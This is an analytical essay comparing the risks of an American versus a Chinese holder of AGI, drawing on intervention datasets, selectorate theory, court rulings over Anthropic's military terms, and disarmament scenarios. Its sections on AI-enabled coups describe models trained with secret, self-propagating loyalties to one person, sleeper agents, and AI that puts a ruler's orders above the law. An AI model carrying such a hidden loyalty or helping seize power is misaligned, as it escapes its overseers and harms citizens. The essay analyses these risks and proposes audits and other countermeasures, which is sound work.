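Some of this is too generous to China. Panickssery writes that China has never attacked a country it doesn't border, but its neighbours have the most to fear. China invaded Vietnam in 1979 and threatens to take Taiwan. He also writes that it has never tried to overthrow a foreign government covertly, but Mao's government supported communist insurgencies in Burma and Malaya. And although China spends a small share of its GDP on its military, its economy is large enough for that share to fund powerful armed forces. China still has no equivalent to America's global network of bases, but it has been willing to coerce other countries.

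### Records of intervention

Researchers have tried to replace lists of notorious cases with systematic counts. In *Covert Regime Change*, O'Rourke (2018) used government archives and presidential libraries to compile a dataset of all American attempts, successful or not, to change foreign governments during the Cold War. The covert methods included assassinating leaders, sponsoring coups and helping dissident groups.

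O'Rourke sorts operations by motive. Offensive operations aim to overthrow a current military rival or break up its alliance, preventive ones try to stop a state from becoming a threat later, and hegemonic ones keep a weaker government subordinate. A holder of AGI could find a preventive motive almost anywhere, since any country with chips and engineers might one day build a competing system.

Levin's *Partisan electoral interventions by the great powers* (2016) covers a milder kind of interference. It includes a case only if a foreign government acted intentionally to help or hurt one side in a national election for the executive, and if the act involved a significant sacrifice or risk, such as spending money or endangering relations. In Thailand in 1969, for instance, the United States secretly gave millions of dollars to one party in order to improve that party's chances, according to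 the records of the committee that approved the payment. Levin leaves out ordinary election monitoring, aid for holding fair elections, and remarks about a candidate without a concrete threat or promise.

Levin also set rules for evidence, because false accusations are common. He counted a covert case only if it had support from at least one of four kinds of source: an official admission, government documents or reliable research based on them, testimony from a former official with direct knowledge, or reporting by journalists known for excellent government sources. In *Introducing PEIG 2.0* (2025), he extended the period and searched again for cases he had missed, which raised the total by 37.4%.

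| Dataset | Intervening state | Period | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Rourke | United States | Cold War, 1947–1989 | 64 covert and 6 overt attempts at regime change |
| Levin, first version | United States | 1946–2000 | 81 election interventions |
| Levin, first version | Soviet Union or Russia | 1946–2000 | 36 election interventions |
| Levin, updated version | Both | 1946–2014 | About 161 election interventions |

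In the first version, the two powers intervened in about one in nine of the 937 competitive elections held in independent countries. The practice has continued since, and the Ralph Bunche Institute's *Inside Jobs*, an interview with Levin, cites a recent Argentine vote held amid a $20 billion American aid package. Levin adds that most interventions are "inside jobs", in which the foreign power works with local politicians who want its help.

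These counts show that an elected American government will interfere with other countries' governments, including elected ones, when it sees an interest in doing so. They do not measure harm, since money for a democratic party and help for a brutal coup could each count as one case. Because neither researcher counted Chinese operations, the figures can't show that China intervenes less.

Levin left China out for lack of evidence. A defector smuggled out summaries of the Soviet secret service archives, and the United States has declassified many files and held congressional investigations of the CIA. No comparable sources exist for China. HKU Bulletin's *When Foreign Governments Meddle in Elections* calls the United States and Russia "easily the most prolific meddlers in the world", but they are also the two countries for which Levin had this kind of evidence.

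The evidence on China comes from open sources. von Sydow finds that China has interfered in every election in Taiwan, through illegal donations, disinformation and pressure on businesses. Before Taiwan's 1996 election it threatened war and tested missiles, which turned voters against the candidates it preferred. In Canada's 2019 election it funded at least 11 candidates, nine Liberals and two Conservatives. There are also documented cases in Australia and the United States. He suspects that many operations outside Taiwan come from opportunistic junior officials rather than a central strategy, and expects that many more have gone unnoticed.

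China usually works more slowly. According to *China's Approach to Influencing Elections and Political Processes to Its Strategic Advantage* (2024), by the American democracy-promotion organisation IRI, most of China's efforts aim to make parties across the political spectrum compatible with its interests rather than to elect a particular one. IRI also cites an intelligence assessment that fear of being caught was a key factor in China's apparent decision not to interfere in the 2020 American election. Such restraint would weaken if AI made interference harder to trace.

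The danger to citizens of a third country depends heavily on which country they are from. A Taiwanese voter has more to fear from Beijing, and a Cuban or Venezuelan has more to fear from Washington. Someone in Kenya or Brazil would have to judge which government is more likely to take an interest in them once intervention becomes easy. The American record gives more documented grounds for worry, partly because the United States has been able to intervene almost anywhere for 80 years.

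### Which government others could correct

Elections are the best argument for a Western holder. One participant in *Why Should I Assume* has a low opinion of Donald Trump's character but still prefers an American AGI, because voters can change the government every four years. He expects that if AI suddenly deprived ordinary people of their incomes, American politics would shift just as fast, perhaps towards a universal basic income. China's leadership could also change course, as it did after Mao, but its citizens could not force it to.

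Courts, newspapers and independent organisations provide other ways to find and correct mistakes. Another participant in the discussion cites the Party's suppression of information about the origins of Covid-19, and expects that the world would hear less about early warnings and reckless decisions if the Party controlled AGI. *China won't win the AI race* similarly argues that a worried employee of a Chinese laboratory would have to raise concerns with the officials above them rather than with the public, and could only hope that those officials would listen.

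American critics of AI can speak out. On 22 November, Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay doubting that people could stay in control of an AI a thousand times more capable than they are. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared it and called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. But *China won't win the AI race* notes that although Americans keep telling pollsters they are sceptical of AI, this has so far had little effect on what their government does.

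American elections protect foreigners much less than they protect Americans, because voters mostly punish what hurts voters. In the period O'Rourke studied, from Harry Truman's presidency to the end of the 1980s, Americans replaced their president several times, but the attempts at regime change continued under both parties. *China won't win the AI race* describes the same continuity in Joe Biden's and Trump's support for Israel despite protests around the world.

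Foreigners do benefit from American openness in another way. O'Rourke and Levin could count American interventions because the government released its files and Congress had investigated the CIA. People in the affected countries can learn what Washington did to them, use it in argument, and find allies in the United States who object. They have no such access to Beijing's files. But this protection is slow, and if power becomes locked in within a few years of AGI, documents that appear 30 years later will not help anyone. The advantage also depends on American checks still working when the government needs fewer people to carry out its orders.

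### What each government says it wants from AI

At the November summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States was proud to lead the world in superintelligence and opposed "any form of globalist regulation", VOA reports. He called the technology "almost completely good" but said people had to watch it. In September he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times.

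These statements are about leadership and growth. They don't support the claim about a Western holder, because they don't present AI as a way to protect elections, courts or rights. Anthropic hopes that American AI will carry democratic values around the world, but the current government may not share that hope. The hope also goes beyond defense, since The Decoder reports that Amodei wants democracies to use AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". Leaders in Beijing who read this would have reason to see an American lead as a threat to their rule.

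Taken at face value, China's official documents on AI fit Robinson's distinction between control at home and non-interference abroad. The 2017 plan for AI sets a goal of world leadership and presents the technology as a way to detect changes in public mood early and maintain social stability. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, China calls for respect for national sovereignty and opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in other countries' internal affairs. China's conduct in Taiwan and Canada is a good reason to doubt its commitment to non-interference, although Beijing regards Taiwan as its own territory.

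Both governments speak more cautiously when they speak together. After Trump and Xi met in September, the White House and China's State Council used nearly the same words to describe their new dialogue as a way to exchange views on risks and benefits. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. The American one calls the subject "Super Intelligence", and the Chinese one calls it AI. The two leaders' November understanding on military decisions does not appear in any written statement released after the talks.

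The Chinese government's actions suggest that it cares about more than speed. According to *China won't win the AI race*, it has publicised court rulings that protect workers from dismissal when AI takes over their jobs, and it has declined Nvidia's H200 chips even though Washington lifted its ban on selling them. The first helps prevent unrest, and the second protects China's own chip industry. We would expect neither from a government that believed whoever reached AGI first would rule the world.

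Anthropic says that Chinese military strategists see AI as the means to catch up with American forces and eventually surpass them, and that China's military is already buying systems that use DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. The American military is also adopting AI, so this is evidence of rivalry more than of a plan for domination. Both efforts could harm a third country near either power.

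### How good a Chinese-dominated future might be

Most comparisons stop at the next few decades, but some people worry mainly about what comes afterwards. A commenter on *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win the AI race?* says that people who prefer an American victory usually expect Chinese control to make the far future much less valuable, rather than to make an AI takeover more likely.

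Life in such a future can look fairly hopeful if we consider only how well people would live and give no separate weight to democracy, diversity or rights. Rulers police speech because they fear losing power. If superintelligence made revolt impossible and everyone knew it, they could ignore most criticism and use small drones to stop the few people who tried violence. Daily life might then be freer than it is in China now.

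The same reasoning applies to the economy. Central planning has usually done worse than markets because planners could not gather and use what millions of buyers and sellers know. A superintelligence might do this well enough to avoid another disaster like the Great Leap Forward, Mao's industrial campaign that ended in mass famine. The average citizen could be rich, healthy and reasonably content.

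Each step has problems. Few authoritarian governments have relaxed their control after securing their position, and freedom of speech is worth little if it can't change anything. The economy that superintelligence creates may also be too complicated for one planner, however intelligent. The worst problem is the treatment of minorities. In a population of trillions, persecuted groups might be too few to affect the average, but partly because the state had assimilated them or kept them out of its new settlements. Because the average improves when victims disappear, it is a poor measure of how good a society is.

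Even if average welfare would be high, there is still a strong reason to expect more from a pluralist society, where people with different values can argue, organise and live in different ways. Over recent centuries people have extended moral concern to peasants, women, ethnic minorities and animals. Such changes often begin with a few people whom the authorities find ridiculous or dangerous. We are probably still making moral mistakes, and a society that lets such people make their case is more likely to discover them.

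Missing such a discovery could do enormous harm. If the future contains vast numbers of animals or conscious digital minds, a society that never learned to care about them could cause suffering that outweighs all its citizens' comforts. A small group of leaders with permanent power would have less reason to listen to anyone who raised the matter. This concern is about political institutions rather than Chinese culture, since Taiwan shares much of the mainland's heritage and has become a pluralist democracy.

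The argument favours pluralism, which isn't quite the same as favouring the United States. Western countries run factory farms on a huge scale. Cruel doctrines flourish in free societies, and groups with their own AI and territory might put them into practice. If copies of a single AGI were the most efficient way to run the whole economy, an American holder, too, could end up presiding over a world with only one set of values. So a Western holder's long-run advantage depends on whether it would allow real disagreement after winning.

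People also disagree about how each government would share the wealth from AGI. In *Why Should I Assume*, one participant expects the Party to distribute the gains more equally, because it keeps business interests under control, while the American rich have taken much of their country's recent growth. Another replies that Xi opposes what he calls "welfarism" and prefers to spend on industry and military strength. Neither describes how a government would treat people abroad. *China won't win the AI race* predicts that America would share future wealth much as it shares its present wealth, which would leave most of the world with little.

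### What past conduct can predict

All of these comparisons use how governments have acted under constraint to predict how they would act without it. The prediction is least reliable where the constraint is the reason a government acted as it did.

Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* argues that Xi put Uyghurs in camps because he feared they would revolt. Nobody could revolt against a ruler who controlled a technological singularity (progress so fast that life afterwards is hard to imagine), so he would have no reason to put anyone in camps. This is an argument against simply extrapolating from today's repression. But that power would also remove reasons to treat people well. Rulers now need their people to work, pay taxes and serve as soldiers, and a ruler with AGI might need none of that. Security was also not the only motive in Xinjiang. The Party has tried to make Uyghurs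 more like the Han majority, and it could still want that after the danger of revolt had gone.

China's restraint overseas may reflect only that it lacked a strong navy, so it may not show how China would use AGI. Panickssery raises this objection to his own argument. A European in 1895 could have dismissed American industrialisation because the United States had almost no army and had barely left its own continent, yet it was soon replacing European governments and dismantling empires. One of Panickssery's readers considers it obvious that China would take over the world if a monopoly on superintelligence made this easy and nearly certain to succeed.

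A state's restraint while it is weak gives us little evidence of how it would behave if it became dominant. Suppose we think a dominant China is equally likely to be aggressive or peaceful. Suppose also that, while weak, the aggressive kind stays out of distant countries 90% of the time and the peaceful kind 95% of the time. If we then see China stay out, we should raise the probability that it is the peaceful kind from 50% to about 51%. These numbers are invented, but the result will be similar whenever weakness would have kept both kinds of state out of distant countries.

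The American record is better evidence than the Chinese one, because the United States has had the power to act. It isn't conclusive, because many of O'Rourke's cases arose from competition with the Soviet Union, and a holder with no rivals would have less to fear. But that competition can't explain the wars Robinson describes, which the United States fought after the Soviet collapse, when it had no equal. On the other hand, the United States showed restraint when it alone had nuclear weapons.

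The best evidence of how each government would act without constraints is how it acts where it already faces the least resistance. The Chinese Communist Party faces the least inside China, where no court or voter can stop it, and the United States faces the least in its dealings with weak foreign countries, whose people can't vote in American elections or retaliate effectively. Both governments have done some of their worst things in these settings. An American therefore has good reason to prefer an American holder, as long as elections and courts continue to protect citizens. If the holder were American, a foreigner would be relying on American goodwill, or on Americans who object to what their government does abroad.

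That may be why people elsewhere have little confidence in either country. *China won't win the AI race* cites a Gallup poll in which more people around the world disapproved than approved of each country's leadership. Gallup did not ask who should control AGI, and people might dislike both governments but still strongly prefer one. The author, who lives under American protection, would probably still choose the United States, but understands why much of the world would not.

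## Whether liberal institutions would still restrain a Western holder

Elections and courts give Americans a reason to prefer an American holder, but they depend on people to carry out their decisions. Marshals who work for the president's own Justice Department enforce federal court orders, including those against the president. When a president loses an election, soldiers and officials have to start obeying the winner. If AI could do these people's jobs, a president who wanted to ignore a court or a vote would need to persuade fewer people.

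### Why rulers have needed people

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from the observation that even a dictator can't arrest people, collect taxes and run power stations alone. Military power depends on soldiers, government on civil servants and the economy on workers, so power has always been spread across many people.

South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law on 3 December 2024 and sent troops to parliament. Many of the soldiers held back, 190 members got into the chamber and voted to end martial law, and Yoon gave way within hours. Machines that followed his orders to the letter could have kept the members out.

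Selectorate theory explains why rulers look after some people and neglect others. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three other political scientists set it out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The selectorate is everyone who has a say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part of it whose support the leader needs to stay in power. The coalition is about half the voters in a democracy, but it may be a dozen generals in a military dictatorship.

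Suppose a leader has 500 units to spend on keeping the coalition loyal. The leader can hand the money to its members, or spend it on courts and hospitals worth 5 units to every person in the country. A coalition of ten generals would get 50 units each in cash, so the leader pays them and builds nothing. A coalition of 500 would get only 1 unit each, so its members prefer the courts and hospitals. The leader switches from bribes to public services once the coalition is larger than 100.

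Supporters also settle for less when the leader can easily replace them. If a leader needs 10 supporters from a selectorate of 1,000, someone who defects to a challenger has only about a 1% chance of a place in the new coalition.

AI could shrink the coalition a leader needs to stay in power. An American president would still need votes to win an election, but elections matter because people count the votes and obey the result. If machines did the counting, guarding and fighting, the coalition could shrink to whoever controlled the machines. Under the theory, the leader would then have no selfish reason to provide for anyone else.

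Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone found that much of selectorate theory's original statistical support disappeared once they properly accounted for how democratic each country was. The theory also leaves out conscience. Yoon's soldiers, for example, weren't holding out for more money. If people often refuse orders because they think the orders are wrong, replacing those people removes more restraint than the theory predicts.

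AI would replace some people sooner than others. Officials, lawyers and analysts work at computers, so they could be replaced early. Soldiers and police would keep their leverage until robots could fight and make arrests. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1. But robots can't yet match people at most physical work. Engineers would have leverage as long as the AI needed people to train and repair it.

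Taxpayers can refuse to pay and workers can strike, but this threatens a government only if it depends on their work. Many governments funded mainly by oil give their citizens little say, though political scientists dispute how much of this is due to oil. A government funded mainly by data centres might need its citizens just as little.

### An unlawful order, person by person

Suppose a president who has just lost an election orders the arrest of several hundred opposition politicians, judges and journalists. The table lists the people needed to carry out the order, with invented numbers.

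| People the order needs | Today | AI does the office work | Robots do the physical work too |
|---|---|---|---|
| President and close aides | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Lawyers who write a justification | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Analysts who find the targets | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| Commanders who pass on the order | 60 | 60 | 20 |
| Officers who make the arrests | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0 |
| Guards, drivers and jailers | 700 | 700 | 0 |
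| Engineers who run the systems | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 3,000 | 2,790 | 50 |

Suppose each person involved has a 1-in-1,000 chance of exposing the plan in time to stop it, whatever the others do. Today the plan would involve 3,000 people, so the chance that nobody exposes it is 0.999^3000, or about 5%. Automating the office work raises this only to about 6%, because thousands of officers and guards still have to take part. Once robots replace them, it rises to 95%.

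Office automation is less safe than that suggests, because AI would first replace the people best placed to raise the alarm. The lawyers and analysts would have known of the order for weeks and had time to warn someone, whereas the arresting officers would hear of it only on the night.

One soldier's refusal to follow an unlawful order also encourages others to refuse. Thousands of copies of the same AI would probably all make the same choice, and that choice would depend on how its developers had trained it. If they had successfully trained it to refuse unlawful orders, every copy would refuse, but otherwise every copy might obey.

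Judges, members of Congress and state governors aren't in the table because the president doesn't need their help. They could still order the prisoners' release or begin an impeachment, but someone would have to carry out their decisions, and machines that obeyed only the president wouldn't do it.

### How AI could help someone seize power

A president could carry out such an order only if the machines put his commands above the law. Forethought calls this singular loyalty and describes how it might arise without anyone planning a coup. In its scenario, the military buys robots to replace soldiers during a crisis with a rival power, and the head of state insists that they obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but never settle which comes first. Fear of China could easily lead to this kind of rushed deployment, so the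 rivalry that makes people want a Western holder could also weaken the restraints on that holder.

An AI could also appear to respect the law while secretly serving one person. In another of Forethought's scenarios, the head of an AI company replaces his staff with AI that obeys him, then orders it to build a hidden loyalty to him into the next generation. That generation does the same to its successors, which the military eventually buys. No other human needs to know about the loyalty. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide their real aims until they can act on them. The military would presumably test what it bought, but its testers could miss a hidden loyalty if the company's technology was far ahead of theirs.

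Some coups wouldn't require any AI in the army. A few executives or officials with exclusive access to the best AI could use it to design weapons, hack the military's robots or find weak points in the constitution. They might not have to defeat the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening. Forethought thinks AI companies could probably afford to run millions or billions of human-level copies by 2030. If faster research can turn one country's small lead over another into an enormous one, it can do the same for a laboratory's lead over the government that oversees it.

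All of this requires AI far more capable than today's. Singular and secret loyalty also require armies and governments to hand their work over to AI. Forethought's view that the risk is significant is a judgement, since nobody has attempted such a coup, and it believes that countermeasures begun now could make the risk very low. The long record of stability in countries like the United States offers limited reassurance, because coups are rare there partly for lack of enough helpers, and a plotter with such AI would not need them.

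A coup in the leading AI country might let the plotters dominate the rest of the world too. Foreigners would live under a ruler whom Americans had not chosen either. In the invented example at the start, racing gained 5% of *D*, the difference in value between a world with a Western holder and one with a Chinese holder. If the Western restraints had a 70% chance of surviving, and a Western holder without them was no better than a Chinese one, the gain would fall to 3.5% of *D*.

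### One Western project or several

Some people want the United States to merge its AI companies' work into one national project, like the one that built the atomic bomb. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines how this would affect racing, security and the concentration of power.

A single project would end the race between American companies, which gives each of them a reason to neglect safety. The benefit may be modest, because regulation could also slow that race, and competition gives companies some reason to build safer products and expose their rivals' mistakes. The project could either ease or intensify the race with China. Pooling the companies' chips might lengthen the American lead and leave more time for caution. But China might centralise its own work in response, or try to slow the Americans, for instance by blockading Taiwan. And a government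 that had created the project to beat China would find it hard to announce a pause.

Security looks like a better argument for merging. Spies would have fewer systems to break into, and the project would have the government's best protection. But the project would also be a more tempting target, and would probably face more serious attacks earlier. The government could instead impose high security standards on several companies.

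Merging rival companies into a single project would remove outsiders who could hold it to account. Rivals have the expertise to detect a secret loyalty and a motive to report it. Competition also forces them to sell their best models, which spreads capability more widely. A single project could keep its best systems to itself, and it would work closely with the president. The government could let many companies adapt and resell the project's models, but it could withdraw that permission more easily than competing companies could stop selling their own.

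Forethought is very unsure, but its best guess is that merging the companies into a single project would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. That seems right if the purpose of an American lead is to protect liberal institutions. A merger might lengthen the lead slightly, but it would remove several of the people who could stop the lead from being misused.

### How well American checks are holding

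The institutions that would have to restrain an American holder of AGI have recently weakened. V-Dem, a research project at the University of Gothenburg, surveys experts on each country and adjusts for how strictly they score. Its Liberal Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1 and combines the quality of elections with the strength of courts, legislatures and individual rights. In V-Dem's 2026 report, the American score fell by about a quarter in a single year, and Congress's power to constrain the president weakened most. For the first time in more than 50 years, V-Dem no longer classed the United States as a liberal democracy, though it still counted it as an electoral democracy.

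Freedom House, an American organisation, records a slower decline. Its analysts award up to 4 points on each of 25 questions about political rights and civil liberties. They gave the United States 94 points out of 100 for 2010 and 83 for 2020. The score has stayed in the low 80s since, and Freedom House still rates the country as free. The two measures differ partly because Freedom House adds up its points, while V-Dem partly multiplies its components, so one weak check lowers V-Dem's whole score.

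Both rely on judgement. Andrew Little and Anne Meng, two political scientists, looked instead at things that can be counted, such as how often governments lose elections. They found little sign of a worldwide decline in democracy over the past decade and suggested that experts may have become more pessimistic. Defenders of expert ratings reply that a government can weaken courts or intimidate critics without changing anything easy to count. That reply has some force for the United States, where the worry is mostly about what happens between elections.

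Neither index measures how many people a president would need to carry out an unlawful order, so the military could automate half its work without changing the American score on either.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War

In 2026 an American company refused to let the U.S. government use its AI in two ways, and the government tried to punish it. The fullest account is Judge Rita Lin's ruling of 27 August, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

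American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its prohibitions on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which had always been in its terms. By January 2026 those terms let the military use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations.

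On 24 February, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the government and its contractors, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Lin noted that the second threat would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security rather than a danger to it.

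Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth banned military contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to defence. The Department then formally designated the company a risk under two laws. The military still used Anthropic's models in the war with Iran, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

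Lin overturned the designation made under one law, which covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system. She found no evidence that Anthropic would do so. The day after the designation, the Department's negotiator told Anthropic that they were "very close" to a deal. She concluded that the government was punishing the company for its public criticism, and that the wider bans were also illegal. The government had already obeyed her temporary order for more than five months despite appealing it, as Axios' *Trump administration appeals Anthropic ruling* (2026) reports.

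On 25 September the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the law behind this designation is broader, covering the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that training Claude to decline certain tasks was manipulation, even if the motive was good. They also found that the Department had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term, not for its opinions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant the law to cover hostile or deceptive acts. She warned that contractors would now have to accept the secretary's terms or risk being called a threat to national security.

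The courts seem to disagree about whether Anthropic can enforce its limits. Lin found that it can't, because it is unable to see how the Department uses Claude or to alter or shut down a model already in place. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the appeals court thought that Anthropic can enforce them through training, and that a defence system might therefore "fail to engage" when needed. Both can be right, because a supplier has little power over an AI it has already delivered but a great deal over the next one it trains.

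On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless Anthropic wins, the Department of War can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it.

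The government obeyed Lin's order, which is evidence that courts still restrain it. But neither court decided whether the government may use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Lin accepted that the Department can choose another supplier, and Hegseth had told Anthropic that he had many suppliers who had never raised its concerns. A company's right to object is worth protecting, but it doesn't limit what the government does with another company's AI.

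The courts are also slow. By late November, the case was still unfinished after more than eight months, while in the worked example of a growing lead, 10 doublings took 4 months.

### Who should set the limits

The government argues that voters choose the president but did not elect Anthropic's chief executive. Hegseth accused the company of trying to seize a veto over military operations. His under secretary, Emil Michael, says Anthropic's leaders suggested that the Department phone them in real time if it needed an exception. He also pointed to an executive who had questioned Claude's use in an operation abroad, apparently the capture of Venezuela's president, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei told the Department that the company did not object to that use.

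Even so, a commander has reason to worry about software whose maker might disapprove of the mission. Thayer (2026) makes this argument for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates by keeping control over lawful military uses.

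Anthropic agrees that the military should make operational decisions. In NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*, Amodei says the exceptions it sought were for broad kinds of use. He argues that current AI is too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, and that existing law was not written for the surveillance AI makes possible. Agencies can buy a great deal of data about Americans without a warrant. People were protected partly because nobody had time to read it all, but AI can process it.

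The weakness of "all lawful uses" is that it permits the executive to do anything Congress has not banned, including things Congress would have banned had it foreseen that AI would make them possible. The executive's own lawyers also usually decide what counts as lawful, at least until someone sues.

An AI company can refuse the military's demands much as a soldier or an official can refuse an order, and a country that is automating those jobs still needs people who can refuse. But a company that could overrule the military would also be dangerous, since the heads of AI companies are among those best placed to stage a coup. It would be better for Congress to set the limits, because its laws would bind every supplier and every defense secretary. Until Congress does so, a company's refusal is still worth having, though it is a poor substitute for law.

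In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei proposes that democracies should use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He would therefore ban domestic mass surveillance and propaganda outright. He sees fully autonomous weapons and AI for strategic decisions as harder cases, because democracies may need them to defend themselves, and he wants safeguards to prevent a few people from controlling them. He also suggests new civil liberties laws, and perhaps a constitutional amendment.

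Someone applying his rule has to decide when a democracy is becoming more like an autocracy, and the government causing that change is the worst judge of it. That is a reason to prefer his specific prohibitions, especially if they become law. The rule also protects citizens more than foreigners. Anthropic's terms protected Americans from mass surveillance but allowed intelligence work and cyberattacks against other countries, so someone in Brazil would have gained little if the Department had accepted those terms.

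### Which safeguards would bind

A safeguard restrains a president only if he can't remove it. Forethought wants governments to adopt rules that official AI must not serve partisan interests and that no single person may direct enough military AI to stage a coup. The strength of such rules depends on how hard they are to change. In January 2026 Hegseth needed only a memorandum to demand "any lawful use" in all the Department's AI contracts. A rule he can rewrite that easily restrains his subordinates but not him. The best evidence that a rule is binding would be a case in which someone enforced it against an official the president wanted to protect.

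Audits could catch hidden loyalties in a model if the auditors have enough access. In a 2025 Anthropic exercise, four teams looked for a hidden objective that the company's researchers had trained into a model. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found it, and the team without that access did not. A company that wanted to hide a loyalty would be harder to catch. Governments could test auditors by planting a loyalty in a model and seeing whether they find it.

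The auditors' employer also matters. The Department and its cloud providers already test each new Claude model before using it, but they have little reason to complain that a model is too loyal to the secretary. Auditors are independent if they can publish an unwelcome finding and keep their jobs.

Buying from several suppliers limits the damage if one of them has built a hidden loyalty into its models. It offers less protection against a president, because suppliers who compete for his contracts have a reason to drop their limits on how their models are used. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the government's break with Anthropic. A supplier that refuses has more leverage when the government can't replace it quickly, and Trump had to give some departments six months to stop using Claude. Whether suppliers can restrain a president therefore depends partly on how long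 replacement would take and whether the other suppliers insist on the same limits.

Forethought counts technically enforced terms of service among the safeguards that no leader can remove alone. The D.C. Circuit's ruling weakens this safeguard, at least in the United States, because the majority treated the restrictions in Claude's training as grounds for excluding Anthropic from defence work. A company can still build such restrictions into its models, but it may lose its military customers if it does.

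Shared access would give Congress, the courts and independent organisations AI as good as the president's, so that they could detect a plot and respond to it. This access would be of little use in a crisis if the president could cut it off. Sharing also adds risk, because a model that is good at finding a plot may also be good at cyberattacks, and each new user gives thieves another chance to steal it. A useful measure of shared access is the delay between a laboratory's first internal use of a model and the first use by outsiders who don't answer to the executive, which can already last months.

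Legislative oversight is the safeguard that could make the others permanent, but V-Dem's scores suggest that it has weakened the most. The law that Lin applied requires the secretary to notify congressional committees when he excludes a supplier. Hegseth sent the letters, but they didn't describe any less drastic measures he had considered, and Anthropic had to sue to undo the designation. Oversight binds the executive if committees can read logs of the instructions given to military AI and Congress has at some point forced the executive to stop using AI in a particular way.

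Congress's strongest check on a president is its control of funding, which works largely because soldiers and officials expect to be paid. Machines need electricity and spare parts but no wages, so a president who had replaced most of his forces with them could hold out much longer after Congress cut off funds.

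## Disarming rivals by force or sabotage

Even a Western government that still obeyed its courts would have to decide what to do about its rivals. Gwern asks supporters of racing how they would use a year's lead, who would carry out the plan, and why we should expect those people to stick to it when easier stopgaps were available. He thinks the leaders of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, should have asked themselves these questions as soon as they knew that neither Germany nor Japan had a serious bomb project. America's bomb was bound to make other countries want one, above all the Soviet Union.

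One answer is to disarm the rival by force or sabotage. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured bombing the Soviet Union at once. Gwern grants that this could in theory have preserved American nuclear supremacy, but says it was never going to happen. Anyone who proposes disarming China has to show that it would work and that a government would do it.

### What lasting disarmament would take

To disarm a rival for good, the holder would have to neutralise its nuclear forces, because a government about to lose them might use them. It would also have to stop the rival's AI projects, including any copies of models hidden outside the main data centres. Surviving scientists would still know how to replace any chips and missiles that were bombed, so the holder would have to keep inspecting for as long as anyone had that knowledge.

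In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considers what the world would need to survive a technology that destroys civilisation by default. At present, states can't watch people closely enough to stop every small group from breaking the law, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely, and a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered badly for it. Bostrom hypothesises that some technology will make devastation extremely likely unless this situation changes, but he leaves open whether the hypothesis is true.

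One of his examples is a technology that makes a first strike safe, so that each power attacks for fear that the other will. An effective world authority could order every state to dismantle the weapons, then inspect as intrusively as necessary to guarantee that nobody rebuilt them. It might keep some weapons itself in case a state tried to rebuild theirs. A Western holder that disarmed everyone else would be doing this job without having been appointed to it.

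The smaller a dangerous project can be, the more intrusive inspections have to be. Suppose building AGI takes 100,000 advanced chips, and better methods halve that number every year. Inspectors could start by watching a few dozen enormous data centres. After 10 years, a project would need only about 100 chips, which might fit in one room, so inspectors would have to watch ordinary offices and homes. The holder could slow this progress by banning AI research, but it would then have to police what scientists write and say to one another.

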